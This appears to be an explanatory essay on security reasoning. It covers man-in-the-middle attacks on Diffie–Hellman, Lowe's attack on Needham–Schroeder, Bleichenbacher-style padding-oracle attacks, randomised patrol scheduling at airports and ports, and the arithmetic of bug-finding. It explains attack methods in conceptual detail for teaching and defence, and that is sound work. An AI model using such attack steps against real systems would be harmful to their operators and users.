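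Mathematicians have since found faster methods, and 200 bits is now far too short. Current systems use primes of about 2,000 bits or more, or a version of the exchange based on elliptic curves. At these sizes, no known method lets an eavesdropper with ordinary computers recover the key, though nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

Now suppose an opponent, Charlie, can replace messages as well as read them. He picks a secret number, 10, and calculates 5¹⁰, which leaves a remainder of 9. He intercepts the numbers Alice and Bob send each other and sends each of them 9 instead. Alice calculates 9⁶ and gets a remainder of 3, which becomes her key. Charlie gets the same key from the 8 she sent. Bob calculates 9⁷ and gets 4 as his key, which Charlie can also work out. When Alice sends a message, Charlie decrypts it with the first key, reads or changes it, and encrypts it for Bob with the second.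 A longer prime doesn't prevent this attack, because Charlie doesn't need to find Alice's or Bob's secret exponent.

This is the man-in-the-middle attack. Anderson and Needham compare it to the mathematician John Conway's recipe for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two grandmasters, one as white and one as black, and relay each one's moves to the other.

Alice's mistake is to assume that the number she received came from Bob. *Authentication* gives her evidence of who sent it. For example, Bob can sign his 17 with a private key, and Alice can check the signature with a public key that she already knows to be his. Charlie can't produce Bob's signature on a 9. He can still cut the line, but he can no longer read the conversation unnoticed. But Alice needs a reliable way to get Bob's public key. Diffie and Hellman proposed a public file, which would need protection against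 unauthorised changes but would not have to be secret. Each user would have to appear in person once to be entered in it.

Interfering is sometimes easier than listening. Diffie and Hellman noted that eavesdropping on a telephone call requires a wiretap, which is technically harder and legally riskier than placing a call under a false name. With radio the reverse is true, because anyone can listen.

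Authentication can also introduce weaknesses. Anderson and Needham's *Robustness principles for public key protocols* describes a version of the exchange, apparently in use on the German railways, in which each side also has a permanent secret exponent. Bob raises any number he receives to the power of this exponent and uses the result as one ingredient of the key. A dishonest partner can send Bob any number. If the partner later obtains the key Bob calculated, they can remove the other ingredient, which they know, and are left with their chosen number raised to Bob's secret exponent. Mike Burmester showed that an attacker can use such results to discover a key that Alice and Bob shared earlier. Cryptographers call anyone or anything that answers an opponent's questions in this way an *oracle*.

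### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, already assumed an opponent as powerful as Charlie. Their intruder could place a computer in every communication path and alter, copy, replay or forge messages. They conceded that this might seem extreme but thought it the only safe assumption. One of their protocols lets Alice and Bob prove their identities using public keys. If they already have each other's keys, it takes three messages:

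1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number and a fresh one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so when it comes back she concludes that she has reached Bob. By the same reasoning, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

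The flaw in the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol went unnoticed for seventeen years. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an attack in which Charlie is a legitimate user of the network and Alice starts an ordinary session with him. Charlie decrypts her first message, which contains a random number, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob believes that Alice is calling and replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this reply, so he forwards it to Alice as if it were his own. She finds her number in it, as she expected, and returns the other number to Charlie, encrypted so that he can read it. Charlie passes that number to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can tell it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his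 own.

Nobody has broken the encryption, and both Alice and Bob have followed the rules. Bob's test shows that Alice has just decrypted his number, but not whom she thought she was answering. That gap is harmless when there is only one session, whether Alice is talking to Charlie or to Bob, but when two sessions overlap, Charlie can use Alice's answer from one in the other.

Lowe fixed the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. If Charlie forwards that message, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Charlie's and stops.

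A proof that the original protocol was correct had already been published. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a model checker, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a small system. He described an intruder who could intercept, replay and forge messages but not break the encryption, and the program found the attack. It found no attack on the corrected protocol in a system with one initiator and one responder. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

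Anderson and Bond call the general difficulty the composition problem. Two systems that are secure separately can leak when someone connects them, and the problem gets worse as the number of parts grows. A bank's secure processor may offer between 30 and 500 functions. One function calculates a PIN by encrypting an account number under a special key, the PIN key, and returns only an encrypted version of the PIN. Another encrypts a communications key under a cash machine's key and returns the result. Each function is harmless alone, but Anderson and Bond describe processors that treated the PIN key and the cash machine's key as the same type. A programmer could submit an account number as if it were a communications key, ask the second function to encrypt it under the PIN key, and receive the unencrypted PIN.

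### From chosen plaintexts to chosen ciphertexts

Cryptographers judge a cipher's strength partly by how much an opponent can see or ask for and still fail to break it. The weakest opponent sees only *ciphertext*, the encrypted form of messages. Diffie and Hellman considered any cipher that failed against this opponent totally insecure. A stronger opponent also knows the *plaintext*, the original wording, of some messages. This can easily happen, for example when a company sends an encrypted press release and later publishes it.

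In a *chosen-plaintext attack*, the opponent picks messages and sees their encrypted forms. Diffie and Hellman traced the idea to military radars developed after the Second World War. The radar sent a changing challenge to an approaching aircraft, which proved it was friendly by encrypting the challenge and sending it back. When the aircraft flew over enemy territory, enemy codebreakers could send it their own challenges and study the replies. A civilian opponent might submit a business proposal to a competitor, hoping the competitor would encrypt it and send it to headquarters.

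The modern definition takes the form of a game. The opponent submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. A tester picks one of them at random, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext, and the opponent has to guess which message it contains. The opponent's advantage is

advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|

A cipher is secure against chosen plaintexts if every opponent with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage, even when they can have as many messages encrypted as they like, including m₀ and m₁. A cipher must include some randomness to meet this definition. If it always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, the opponent could have m₀ and m₁ encrypted and compare the results with the ciphertext they were given.

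In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the opponent can also have the tester decrypt any ciphertext except the one the opponent has to guess about. In the strongest version, the opponent can keep making requests after seeing that ciphertext and base each request on earlier answers.

Security against chosen plaintexts does not guarantee security against this opponent. Many ciphers combine the message with a random-looking string of bits, so that flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. The opponent can flip the last bit of the ciphertext in question and ask the tester to decrypt the result. The tester has to comply because the altered ciphertext is different from the original. The opponent receives the original message with its last bit flipped, and so wins every time.

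Cryptographers often regarded weakness against chosen ciphertexts as purely theoretical, because it seemed unlikely that anyone would decrypt messages for an opponent.

### Error messages as answers

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that an attacker needs only one bit of information from each query, not a full decryption. Some web servers revealed that bit in their error messages.

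RSA is a public-key cipher that encrypts a number m by raising it to a public power e and keeping the remainder after division by a public number n. If someone multiplies the ciphertext by sᵉ, the result decrypts to m × s. With e = 3 and n = 55, for example, the message 7 becomes 343, which leaves a remainder of 13. An opponent who does not know the message can multiply 13 by 2³ to get 104, which leaves a remainder of 49. If the key's owner agrees to decrypt the harmless-looking 49, the answer is 14, which the opponent halves to recover the original message, 7.

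PKCS #1, the standard that Bleichenbacher attacked, adds *padding* to the message before encryption. The padded block starts with the fixed bytes 00 and 02, followed by random filler. In SSL 3.0, a predecessor of the TLS protocol that now secures web connections, the browser chose a secret and sent it to the server in this form. If the decrypted block had the wrong format, the server sent an error message and closed the connection. An attacker who had recorded somebody else's encrypted secret could multiply it by sᵉ for various values of s and see which results the server accepted. Whenever the server accepted one, the attacker knew that m × s began with 00 02, which confined m to certain ranges.

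For the usual key lengths, a random block has the right format as rarely as once in about 360,000 tries. After a few successes, only one range remains, and the attacker can choose values of s that succeed about once in 11 tries. Each of these successes roughly halves the range. For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher's formula gives a total of about 1.1 million queries, with only about 11,000 in this last stage. The attack therefore becomes much faster once the attacker has learned enough to choose queries well. In Bleichenbacher's experiments, the whole attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries.

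The server would later have required proof that the attacker knew the secret, but by then it had already given its answer. Bleichenbacher reported that Hal Finney had checked three SSL servers. One checked only the format. Another made further checks but still allowed the attack because it sent different error messages for different failures, while the third leaked nothing.

Similar attacks kept appearing. The next version of the standard used a padding method called OAEP, which resisted Bleichenbacher's attack. But Manger found another adaptive attack that works on OAEP and needs only slightly more than log₂ n queries, or just over a thousand for a 1,024-bit key. He also explained why implementations were very likely to be vulnerable. Fifteen years after Bleichenbacher's paper, much cryptographic hardware still used the old padding. In *The "Million Message Attack" in 15,000 Messages*, Bardou,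 Focardi and colleagues (2013) thought people might not have taken the attack seriously because it was known for needing a million queries. They cut the number to 15,000.

*The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher's CAT* describes a later attack on TLS that obtains the answers from traces in a processor's cache. The attack's main difficulty was time, because most browsers drop a connection after 30 seconds and each query depends on earlier answers. The researchers overcame this by dividing the work among several servers that shared the same certificate.

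### Defences and their costs

The most thorough defence is *authenticated encryption*. The sender adds a tag, a short check value calculated from the ciphertext with a secret key. The receiver verifies the tag before decrypting and discards any message that fails. With a 128-bit tag, a random guess passes about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. An opponent who alters a ciphertext therefore learns only that the receiver rejected it, which they could have predicted. Bleichenbacher recommended checking a message immediately after decryption or, preferably, before it.

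The tag adds 16 bytes to every message, which is negligible for a film but can be more than the whole content of a temperature reading. The receiver must also hold back the message until the check is complete, and both sides need to share a key. For the public-key step that often sets up this key, AQtive Guard's *Chosen ciphertext attacks* recommends methods with a proof of security against chosen ciphertexts, such as OAEP. The proof for OAEP relies on an idealised model of hash functions, and Manger's attack shows that an implementation can still leak information that the proof assumes is hidden.

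A server can also give the same response to every failure. This is easy to add to an existing system, and Bleichenbacher thought it would have made his attack on SSL impractical if the servers had also checked the protocol version inside the decrypted block. But it is hard to maintain, because the responses must match in timing as well as wording, and a programmer who later adds a helpful error message can undo the protection. Honest users also lose information that would help them correct their mistakes. Cryptosmith's *The Strong Password Dilemma* finds that password systems break six of eight well-known rules for usable software, largely because of features meant to frustrate trial and error.

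Even when a system gives uniform responses, an opponent still learns whether it accepted or refused a request. Anderson and Bond imagine a sabotaged bank processor that stops whenever it processes one specific eight-digit PIN. Customers would hardly ever notice, but a programmer who can run a thousand transactions a second could try 100 million account numbers in about 28 hours and could expect to find one with that PIN.

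Limiting the number of queries works well when each answer reveals little. According to CERT, the router maker Technicolor locked its devices for five minutes after five failed attempts, and its own test showed that trying every PIN would take about 189 hours. If the router had not confirmed the first half of the PIN separately, the search would have taken about 19 years under the same limit. Technicolor planned to lock the feature after ten failures until the owner reset it. That would stop the search, but it would also let anyone within range disable the feature by entering ten wrong PINs. To be of much use against the attack on bank PINs, a limit would have to be below 15 to 25 queries per account.

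The designers of TLS 1.3 removed the vulnerable step. Asecuritysite's *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains that browsers no longer send the shared secret through RSA, and that the two sides normally use an elliptic-curve version of Diffie–Hellman instead. Old software that supports only the RSA method can't connect to a server that has dropped it, so many operators kept the older protocol available as well. The attack in *The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher's CAT* exploited this kind of compatibility by forcing connections back to a weaker version.

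## Moving second: defences the opponent can observe

An attacker can learn a lot about some defences by watching them. Anyone who sits in a car opposite a warehouse for a month will know when the guard makes the rounds. The defender has moved first by settling on a routine, and the attacker can choose the best response to it. How much the attacker gains depends on exactly what they can see.

### Two targets and one guard

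Suppose a company has two stores, with goods worth 10 in the first and 6 in the second, and one guard, who can watch only one store a night. Each night a thief tries one of the stores, and takes everything in it if the guard is at the other store and nothing otherwise.

Suppose first that the thief picks by habit and goes to the first store on 30% of nights, whatever the guard does. If the guard is always at the first store, the company loses an average of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 a night. If the guard is always at the second, the company loses an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Splitting the guard's nights between the stores gives an average loss between these two, so the best plan is to guard the second store every night.

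Suppose a company can guard only one of its two stores each night, and a thief can take 10 from the first or 6 from the second if it is unguarded. If the company always guards the second store, a thief who watches for a week will notice and rob the first every night, so the company loses 10 a night. Guarding the first store every night is better against this thief, because the company then loses only the 6 from the second.

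The company can do better still if it picks the guard's position at random each evening. Suppose it sends the guard to the first store with probability q. A thief who goes to the first store takes 10(1 − q) on average, and one who goes to the second takes 6q. Raising q makes the first store safer and the second more exposed, so the larger of the two amounts is smallest when they are equal:

10(1 − q) = 6q, so q = 10/16 = 0.625

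Both amounts are then 3.75, so even a thief who knows the probability is 0.625 can't take more than that a night on average. Game theorists call a choice made at random with set probabilities a *mixed strategy*.

Now suppose the thief can also see where the guard is standing before choosing a store. The thief takes 6 when the guard is at the first store and 10 when the guard is at the second, so the company's average loss is 6q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 4q. This is smallest when q = 1, so the company should go back to guarding the first store every night, which limits its loss to 6.

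| Guard's plan | Thief follows a habit | Thief knows the plan | Thief sees each night's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first store | 4.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Always the second store | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| First store with probability 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

Against the thief with a habit, the company loses 0.75 a night more with the random plan than with the best plan. It accepts this extra loss as insurance, because if it guards the second store every night and is wrong about the habit, it loses 10. The random plan also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since only each night's draw has to stay secret, as with the secret bit order and the self-selected committees described earlier.

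### The minimax theorem

The thief can do the same calculation. If the thief goes to the first store with probability r, the company loses 6(1 − r) on average when the guard is at the first store and 10r when the guard is at the second. Both losses equal 3.75 when r = 0.375, so the thief can also guarantee an average of 3.75, even if the company knows the thief's probabilities. The thief goes to the poorer store more often because the guard is usually at the richer one.

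John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in games of this kind. If L(q, r) is the average loss when the defender uses the mixed strategy q and the attacker uses r, then

min over q of max over r of L(q, r) = max over r of min over q of L(q, r)

On the left, the defender picks a mixed strategy first and the attacker replies to it; on the right, the attacker goes first. The theorem means that nobody gains by moving second, as long as the first player can randomise and keep the draw secret. Without randomisation, the order matters. The company would lose 6 if it went first, but nothing if the thief went first, because the guard would be waiting at the right store.

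The theorem assumes two players, each with a finite number of options, and that whatever one loses the other gains. It also assumes that both care only about averages, which would be wrong for a company that a single loss of 10 would bankrupt. To calculate the 0.625, the company has to know what the goods are worth to the thief. If the thief can't sell the goods in the first store, the two sides' interests are no longer exactly opposed, and a different kind of game applies.

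### Committing to a plan

In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and picks their best reply. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) gave a small example in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* where going first is an advantage. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
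|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives the leader more than b whichever reply the follower makes. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between a and b, the follower can expect 0.5 from c and 1 from d. The follower therefore plays d, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader could get almost 3.67 by playing a slightly less than two thirds of the time. At two thirds or more, d would no longer be the follower's better reply.

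This works only if the follower sees the commitment and believes it. A follower who hasn't seen it may well play c, and the leader then gets only 1.5 from flipping the coin. In the two-store game, announcing the plan would neither help nor hurt the company.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) addresses the concern that a defender often can't tell whether attackers have observed the plan. It proves that, for an important class of security games, a plan that is optimal against an attacker who has observed it is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which kind it faces. The paper also gives an example of a game in which this result fails.

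### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport were among the first to use these games. They did not have enough officers to watch every road into the airport, or enough dog teams for all eight terminals. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police used to set up one vehicle checkpoint each day, leave it in place all day, and move it from road to road in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who had written down the sequence could tell which road would have the checkpoint on a given date.

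In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR, a program that draws up random schedules, for their checkpoints. They began using it for dog patrols that November. ARMOR treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game with several possible types of attacker, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals. Each type has its own payoffs and probability. Experts estimated how much harm an attack on each target would do, and ARMOR sends officers more often to the targets where the harm would be greatest.

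With one type of attacker, a computer can find the best plan by going through the targets one at a time. For each target, it finds the defender's best random plan among those that would make this target the attacker's first choice, then it keeps the best of these plans. With several types, it would have to do this for every combination of the types' first choices. Eight targets and five types give 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Pita and colleagues used an algorithm that avoids listing the combinations by dealing with each type separately, though its running time can still grow exponentially.

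ARMOR's effect on security is hard to measure. Attacks on airports are rare, and nobody can count the attacks that a schedule deterred. Taylor and his co-authors thought that switching the system on and off to compare the results would be impractical and possibly unethical, so they relied on several kinds of indirect evidence.

In the mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams sent out uniformly at random. This assumes that attackers choose perfectly and have exactly the payoffs in the model. ARMOR's schedule is the best possible under those assumptions, so it was bound to beat any other schedule with the same number of dogs. The comparison mainly estimates how large the margin would be if the assumptions were right. Taylor and colleagues also quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack in the model. The best plan stayed the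 same for one checkpoint and for three, and changed slightly for two.

They also reported laboratory experiments in which people tried to steal gold guarded by pirates and were paid by how well they did. Some players saw none of the defender's strategy, while others saw all of it. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition. These results are better evidence than the model alone because the players could behave irrationally, but volunteers may not choose as terrorists do.

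The operational record is harder to interpret. In January 2009, officers found firearms at seven stops. At one of them, a car contained 16 handguns, four rifles, another pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and his co-authors called such data encouraging but not conclusive. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that firearm and drug seizures increased significantly after the police began using ARMOR, and that they kept using it for another ten years. But a larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once, which would have produced more seizures under any schedule.

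### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR's model assumed that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities exactly and always picks the best target. Real attackers may have watched for only a few days, and they make mistakes. When the US Coast Guard wanted a similar program for its patrols in the port of Boston, the researchers therefore used a different model of the attacker. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) described the resulting program, which had been in use since April 2011.

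PROTECT uses a *quantal response* model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but may choose any of them. If Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from target i, the probability of an attack on it is

P(i) = e^(λUᵢ) / Σ e^(λUⱼ), summed over all targets j

The number λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. When λ is 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random and one with λ = 4 almost perfectly. The researchers treated 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range and found that planning for λ = 1.5 gave the best average result across it.

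In the game with the two stores, suppose the thief has λ = 0.1. The company's best plan is then to guard the first store about 78% of the time, which reduces its loss from 3.75 to 3.59. But if the thief chooses perfectly, they will go to the second store every night, and the company will lose 4.68. So the company saves a little if it is right about the thief's mistakes, but loses a good deal more if it is wrong.

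An and colleagues found a better trade-off in simulations of Boston. Across the whole plausible range of λ, PROTECT's plan did better than a plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The advantage grew when they assumed that crews did not always follow the schedule, for instance because of other duties. A plan for a perfect attacker tends to make several targets equally attractive, and if patrols fall short at any one of them, that target becomes the weak point. Likewise, in the example of the two stores, if the guard is at the first store only 52.5% of the time instead of the planned 62.5%, a thief who notices takes 4.75 a night.

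The evaluation in Boston included records of actual patrols. Before PROTECT, crews patrolled far more on one day of the week and far less on another, and on some days they visited less valuable targets more often than valuable ones. Afterwards the weekly pattern disappeared and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers study the port before and after, and the team judged that deterrence had improved. Crews began to report illicit activity, which no documented reports had mentioned before, although the number of boats had not increased. However, the mock attackers had helped to improve the crews' instructions at the same time, so the improvements can't all be attributed to PROTECT.

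Some Coast Guard staff doubted that the schedules were random. One of them pointed out that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. If all 24 hours are equally likely, the chance that 60 patrols miss a particular hour is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8%, so on average about two hours of the day will have no patrol starts. People who draw up schedules by hand tend to avoid such gaps, which makes their schedules easier to predict.

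The U.S. Coast Guard later tested PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and Long Beach. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a survey, acknowledges that evaluations of these early systems could be quite limited. It describes a later project, TRUSTS, as the largest field test of security games by duration and number of officers. It also reports that models of imperfect attackers improved the defenders' results.

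### When to reset a system

Timing can be as predictable as place. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied intruders who can take over a computer system completely without the owner noticing. In their game, a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can seize it at any moment by making a move, which has a cost. The defender's move might be to reinstall the server from a clean copy, and the attacker's to break in again. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by making a move. Each player's score is

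benefit = share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time

Suppose the defender resets the server every day at midnight and the attacker breaks in once a day at a random time. On average the break-in comes twelve hours before the next reset, so the attacker holds the server half the time.

An attacker who has found out when the resets happen can keep control for much longer with the same effort. If the reset is at midnight, breaking in one minute later gives them control for 1,439 of the day's 1,440 minutes. The defender still has to do a reset every day, but it keeps the attacker out for only one minute.

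The defender can prevent this by making the resets *memoryless*. In every minute there is a chance of 1 in 1,440 that a reset will occur, however long ago the last one was. There is still one reset a day on average, but knowing when the last one happened is no help in predicting the next. Suppose the attacker breaks in every 24 hours. The probability that no reset has occurred t days after a break-in is e^(−t), so the attacker's average share of the day is

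∫ e^(−t) dt from 0 to 1 = 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

This is worse for the defender than the 50% under midnight resets, because random resets are sometimes close together and sometimes days apart. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that if the attacker gets no information about the defender, regular resets with a random starting time beat every other schedule of the same average rate in the class they studied. But if the attacker can learn when the last reset happened, regular resets are a poor choice. Memoryless resets make that information useless, and the attacker's best reply is to break in at regular intervals. Breaking in every six hours instead of every 24 would raise the attacker's share to 88%, but would take four times as many break-ins.

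The cost of moves can matter more than their timing. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as two days of control are worth, and the defender resets the system every midnight. Even a perfectly timed break-in then loses money, because it gives the attacker at most one day of control. A rational attacker will give up, even though they know exactly when each reset will happen. The defender benefits only if resets are cheap, and van Dijk and his co-authors saw great potential in virtual machines, which a data centre can quickly restore from a clean copy.

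They also found that a defender can often do better by waiting for a fixed time after each reset before starting the memoryless draw. In one set of simulations, a break-in cost twice as much as a reset. With memoryless resets alone, the defender had to reset every 10 units of time on average to keep the attacker out. With a fixed wait of 12 units before each draw, the defender needed to reset only about every 18 units, and its benefit rose from 0.5 to 0.72. Whether any schedule is best against an attacker who learns remained open.

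FlipIt is a simplified model in which every move succeeds immediately and gives complete control. A real intruder may need weeks to get back in after a reset, or only minutes if the owner has not fixed the flaw. People still use the basic game. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders but still assumes that nobody can control only part of the resource.

### Metal detectors and changes of method

An attacker who can't get past a defence may attack something else. Suppose the company with the two stores installs a strong safe in the first, so that a thief there can take only 4 instead of 10, but doesn't change the guard's plan. Against the thief with a habit, the average loss falls from 3.75 to 3.08. A thief who knows the plan will go to the second store every night, where the average loss is still 6 × 0.625 = 3.75, so the safe doesn't reduce the loss to this thief. To benefit from it, the company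 has to guard the second store more often. If it guards the first store only 40% of the time, the average loss at either store is 2.4.

Economists have looked for this effect in terrorism. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Walter Enders explains that he and Todd Sandler expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as firms do. If one type of attack comes to take more resources, a group should switch to similar types. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards. The study did not show whether the would-be hijackers had given up or done something else.

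In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler used quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They built a statistical model that predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, then tested whether those numbers shifted after a new policy took effect. After metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, while kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. They also found that some types of attack were complements, meaning that they rise and fall together, so a policy against one type can reduce another.

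*UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased as hijackings fell. International agreements against terrorism had no discernible effect in its data. Such agreements may do little to make an attack harder, whereas a metal detector does so directly.

The evidence for substitution is suggestive but not strong. Nobody assigned metal detectors to airports at random, and other things changed at about the same time. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or punish hijackers, which may account for part of the fall in hijackings. A later systematic review, summarised by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings but said only that they may shift terrorists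 towards other attacks.

A defence may be worthwhile even if substitution occurs. A thief who takes 6 because he can no longer take 10 does less damage. But the number of attacks can be a misleading measure of success. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more human harm. Because attackers can switch targets, the chance of an attack on a given target depends on how well the defender protects both it and everything else.

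### Learning from experience

The company could calculate its best plan because it knew what was in both stores. A defender who doesn't know the losses in advance can try to learn from experience, by starting with a random plan and gradually favouring the actions that have led to the smallest losses. Computer scientists measure such methods by their *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. The guard has two such actions, watching the first store every night or watching the second every night.

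With a good learning method, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In EXP3, a well-known example, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Against the thief with the 30% habit, the company would gradually learn to guard the second store and lose little more than 3 a night. Even if the thief adapts, low regret keeps the company's long-run average loss from rising much above 3.75 a night, as long as the thief can't see each night's draw.

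In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) pointed out a problem with this measure. The measure compares the learner's loss with the loss another action would have produced if the opponent had behaved the same way, but an adaptive opponent would have behaved differently. For example, a company reviewing a month of thefts might conclude that it would have lost less by guarding the second store every night, but the thief would then have changed stores.

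They therefore defined *policy regret*, which takes the opponent's reactions into account:

policy regret = learner's expected total loss − smallest total loss from playing one action throughout, with the opponent reacting to that action

No learning method can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent, and the proof needs only one decision. Some action has a positive probability p of being the learner's first choice. If the learner starts with that action, the opponent makes it lose 1 in every later round. Otherwise, the learner loses nothing. Over T rounds the learner loses about p × T on average, while a learner who played any other action throughout would have lost nothing. If the learner tosses a coin to make its first choice, its policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its choices after the first round make no difference.

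An example of such an opponent would be a gang that returns every night for years if its first burglary succeeds and never comes back if it fails. The defender cannot learn how the gang behaves before making the decision that matters.

Learning becomes possible again if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of past rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) classifies opponents by how many rounds they remember, from none, like the thief with a habit, to all of them. Arora and colleagues showed that against an opponent with a fixed memory, the learner can succeed by keeping to each choice for a long block of rounds. The opponent's memory of the previous choice then affects only the start of each block, and the learner can measure the new choice's actual loss over the rest. With EXP3, the policy regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of the square root of T. Ignoring constants, that is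 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds, so the learner needs far more rounds to bring the average regret down to the same level.

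## One gap against all gaps: the arithmetic of searching for weaknesses

The company with two stores knew both places a thief could rob, but neither the owner of a large computer system nor an attacker knows every way into it, so both have to search. According to a common saying, the attacker has the easier job, because the attacker needs to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. Whether this is true depends on how many weaknesses the system has, whether the attacker needs one or several, and what happens after a failed attempt.

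### Anderson's bug arithmetic

In 2001, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* put numbers on the saying, using an imaginary operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from the British Army's computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The army's defender has 10 million hours of testing a year.

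A tester who works for t hours finds any particular bug with probability

1 − e^(−t / 1,000,000,000)

When t is far below a billion, the chance of finding a given bug is close to t divided by a billion. For the attacker, that chance is one in a million, so with a million bugs to find, he finds one a year on average. For the defender it is 1%, so the defender finds about 10,000 bugs a year, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is also 1%.

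Anderson's paper says that the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. On his own assumptions, the figures should be 10,000 and 1%, which strengthens his conclusion. He also wrote that the defender will find the bug after ten years, but the chance by then is only about 9.5%, and the attacker will have about nine more bugs. The defender would need 69 years for an even chance of finding one particular bug.

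Only some bugs affect security. Anderson noted that if 1% of them do, the attacker needs about 100 volunteers to find one in a year. Together, the volunteers still work only a hundredth as many hours as the defender.

### Fewer bugs and a smaller trusted core

Anderson saw two main ways out of this problem. The first is to remove a whole class of bugs at once. In a stack overflow, for example, a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, and the excess overwrites the memory next to it. If half of the security bugs are stack overflows, a better compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) might remove them all without anyone finding each one. With half as many bugs, the attacker needs twice as long to find one. If the designers could remove 99% of the bugs, he would need 100 years of his spare time.

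The second way out is to shrink the *trusted computing base*, the part of a system that must work correctly for the whole to be secure. Suppose this part is a thousandth of the system and has 1,000 of its million bugs. Testers can now concentrate on much less code, so suppose each bug takes an average of a million hours to find instead of a billion. The attacker still finds about one bug a year, but the defender, with 10 million hours of testing, now has a 99.995% chance of finding that same bug.

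Anderson doubted that such a small base would be available soon, because it would make applications harder to write and operating system vendors need to attract application developers.

### Parallel entrances and serial layers

The saying fits a system with many separate entrances, any one of which is enough for the attacker. If there are n entrances and each is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is open is

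1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each entrance to a building is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 10% for 10 entrances and 87% for 200. To reduce that chance to 1% for 200 entrances, the owner would have to make each of them safe with probability 0.99995.

The saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once fits badly if the attacker has to get through several layers in turn, such as a firewall, a password and a limit on what each account can read. The defender can then stop the attack at any one layer. If there are k independent layers and the attacker gets past each one half the time, the chance of getting past them all is 0.5ᵏ, or about 0.1% for ten layers.

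In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore use a medieval city to show that security can depend on either the weakest effort or the total effort. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city is only as safe as its laziest and most cowardly family makes it. If the outcome depends on a war of attrition, everyone's efforts add up. In a model by the economist Hal Varian, adding people makes systems that depend on the weakest effort less reliable and systems that depend on total effort more reliable. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers, because one careless programmer can create a vulnerability, while the work of testers adds up.

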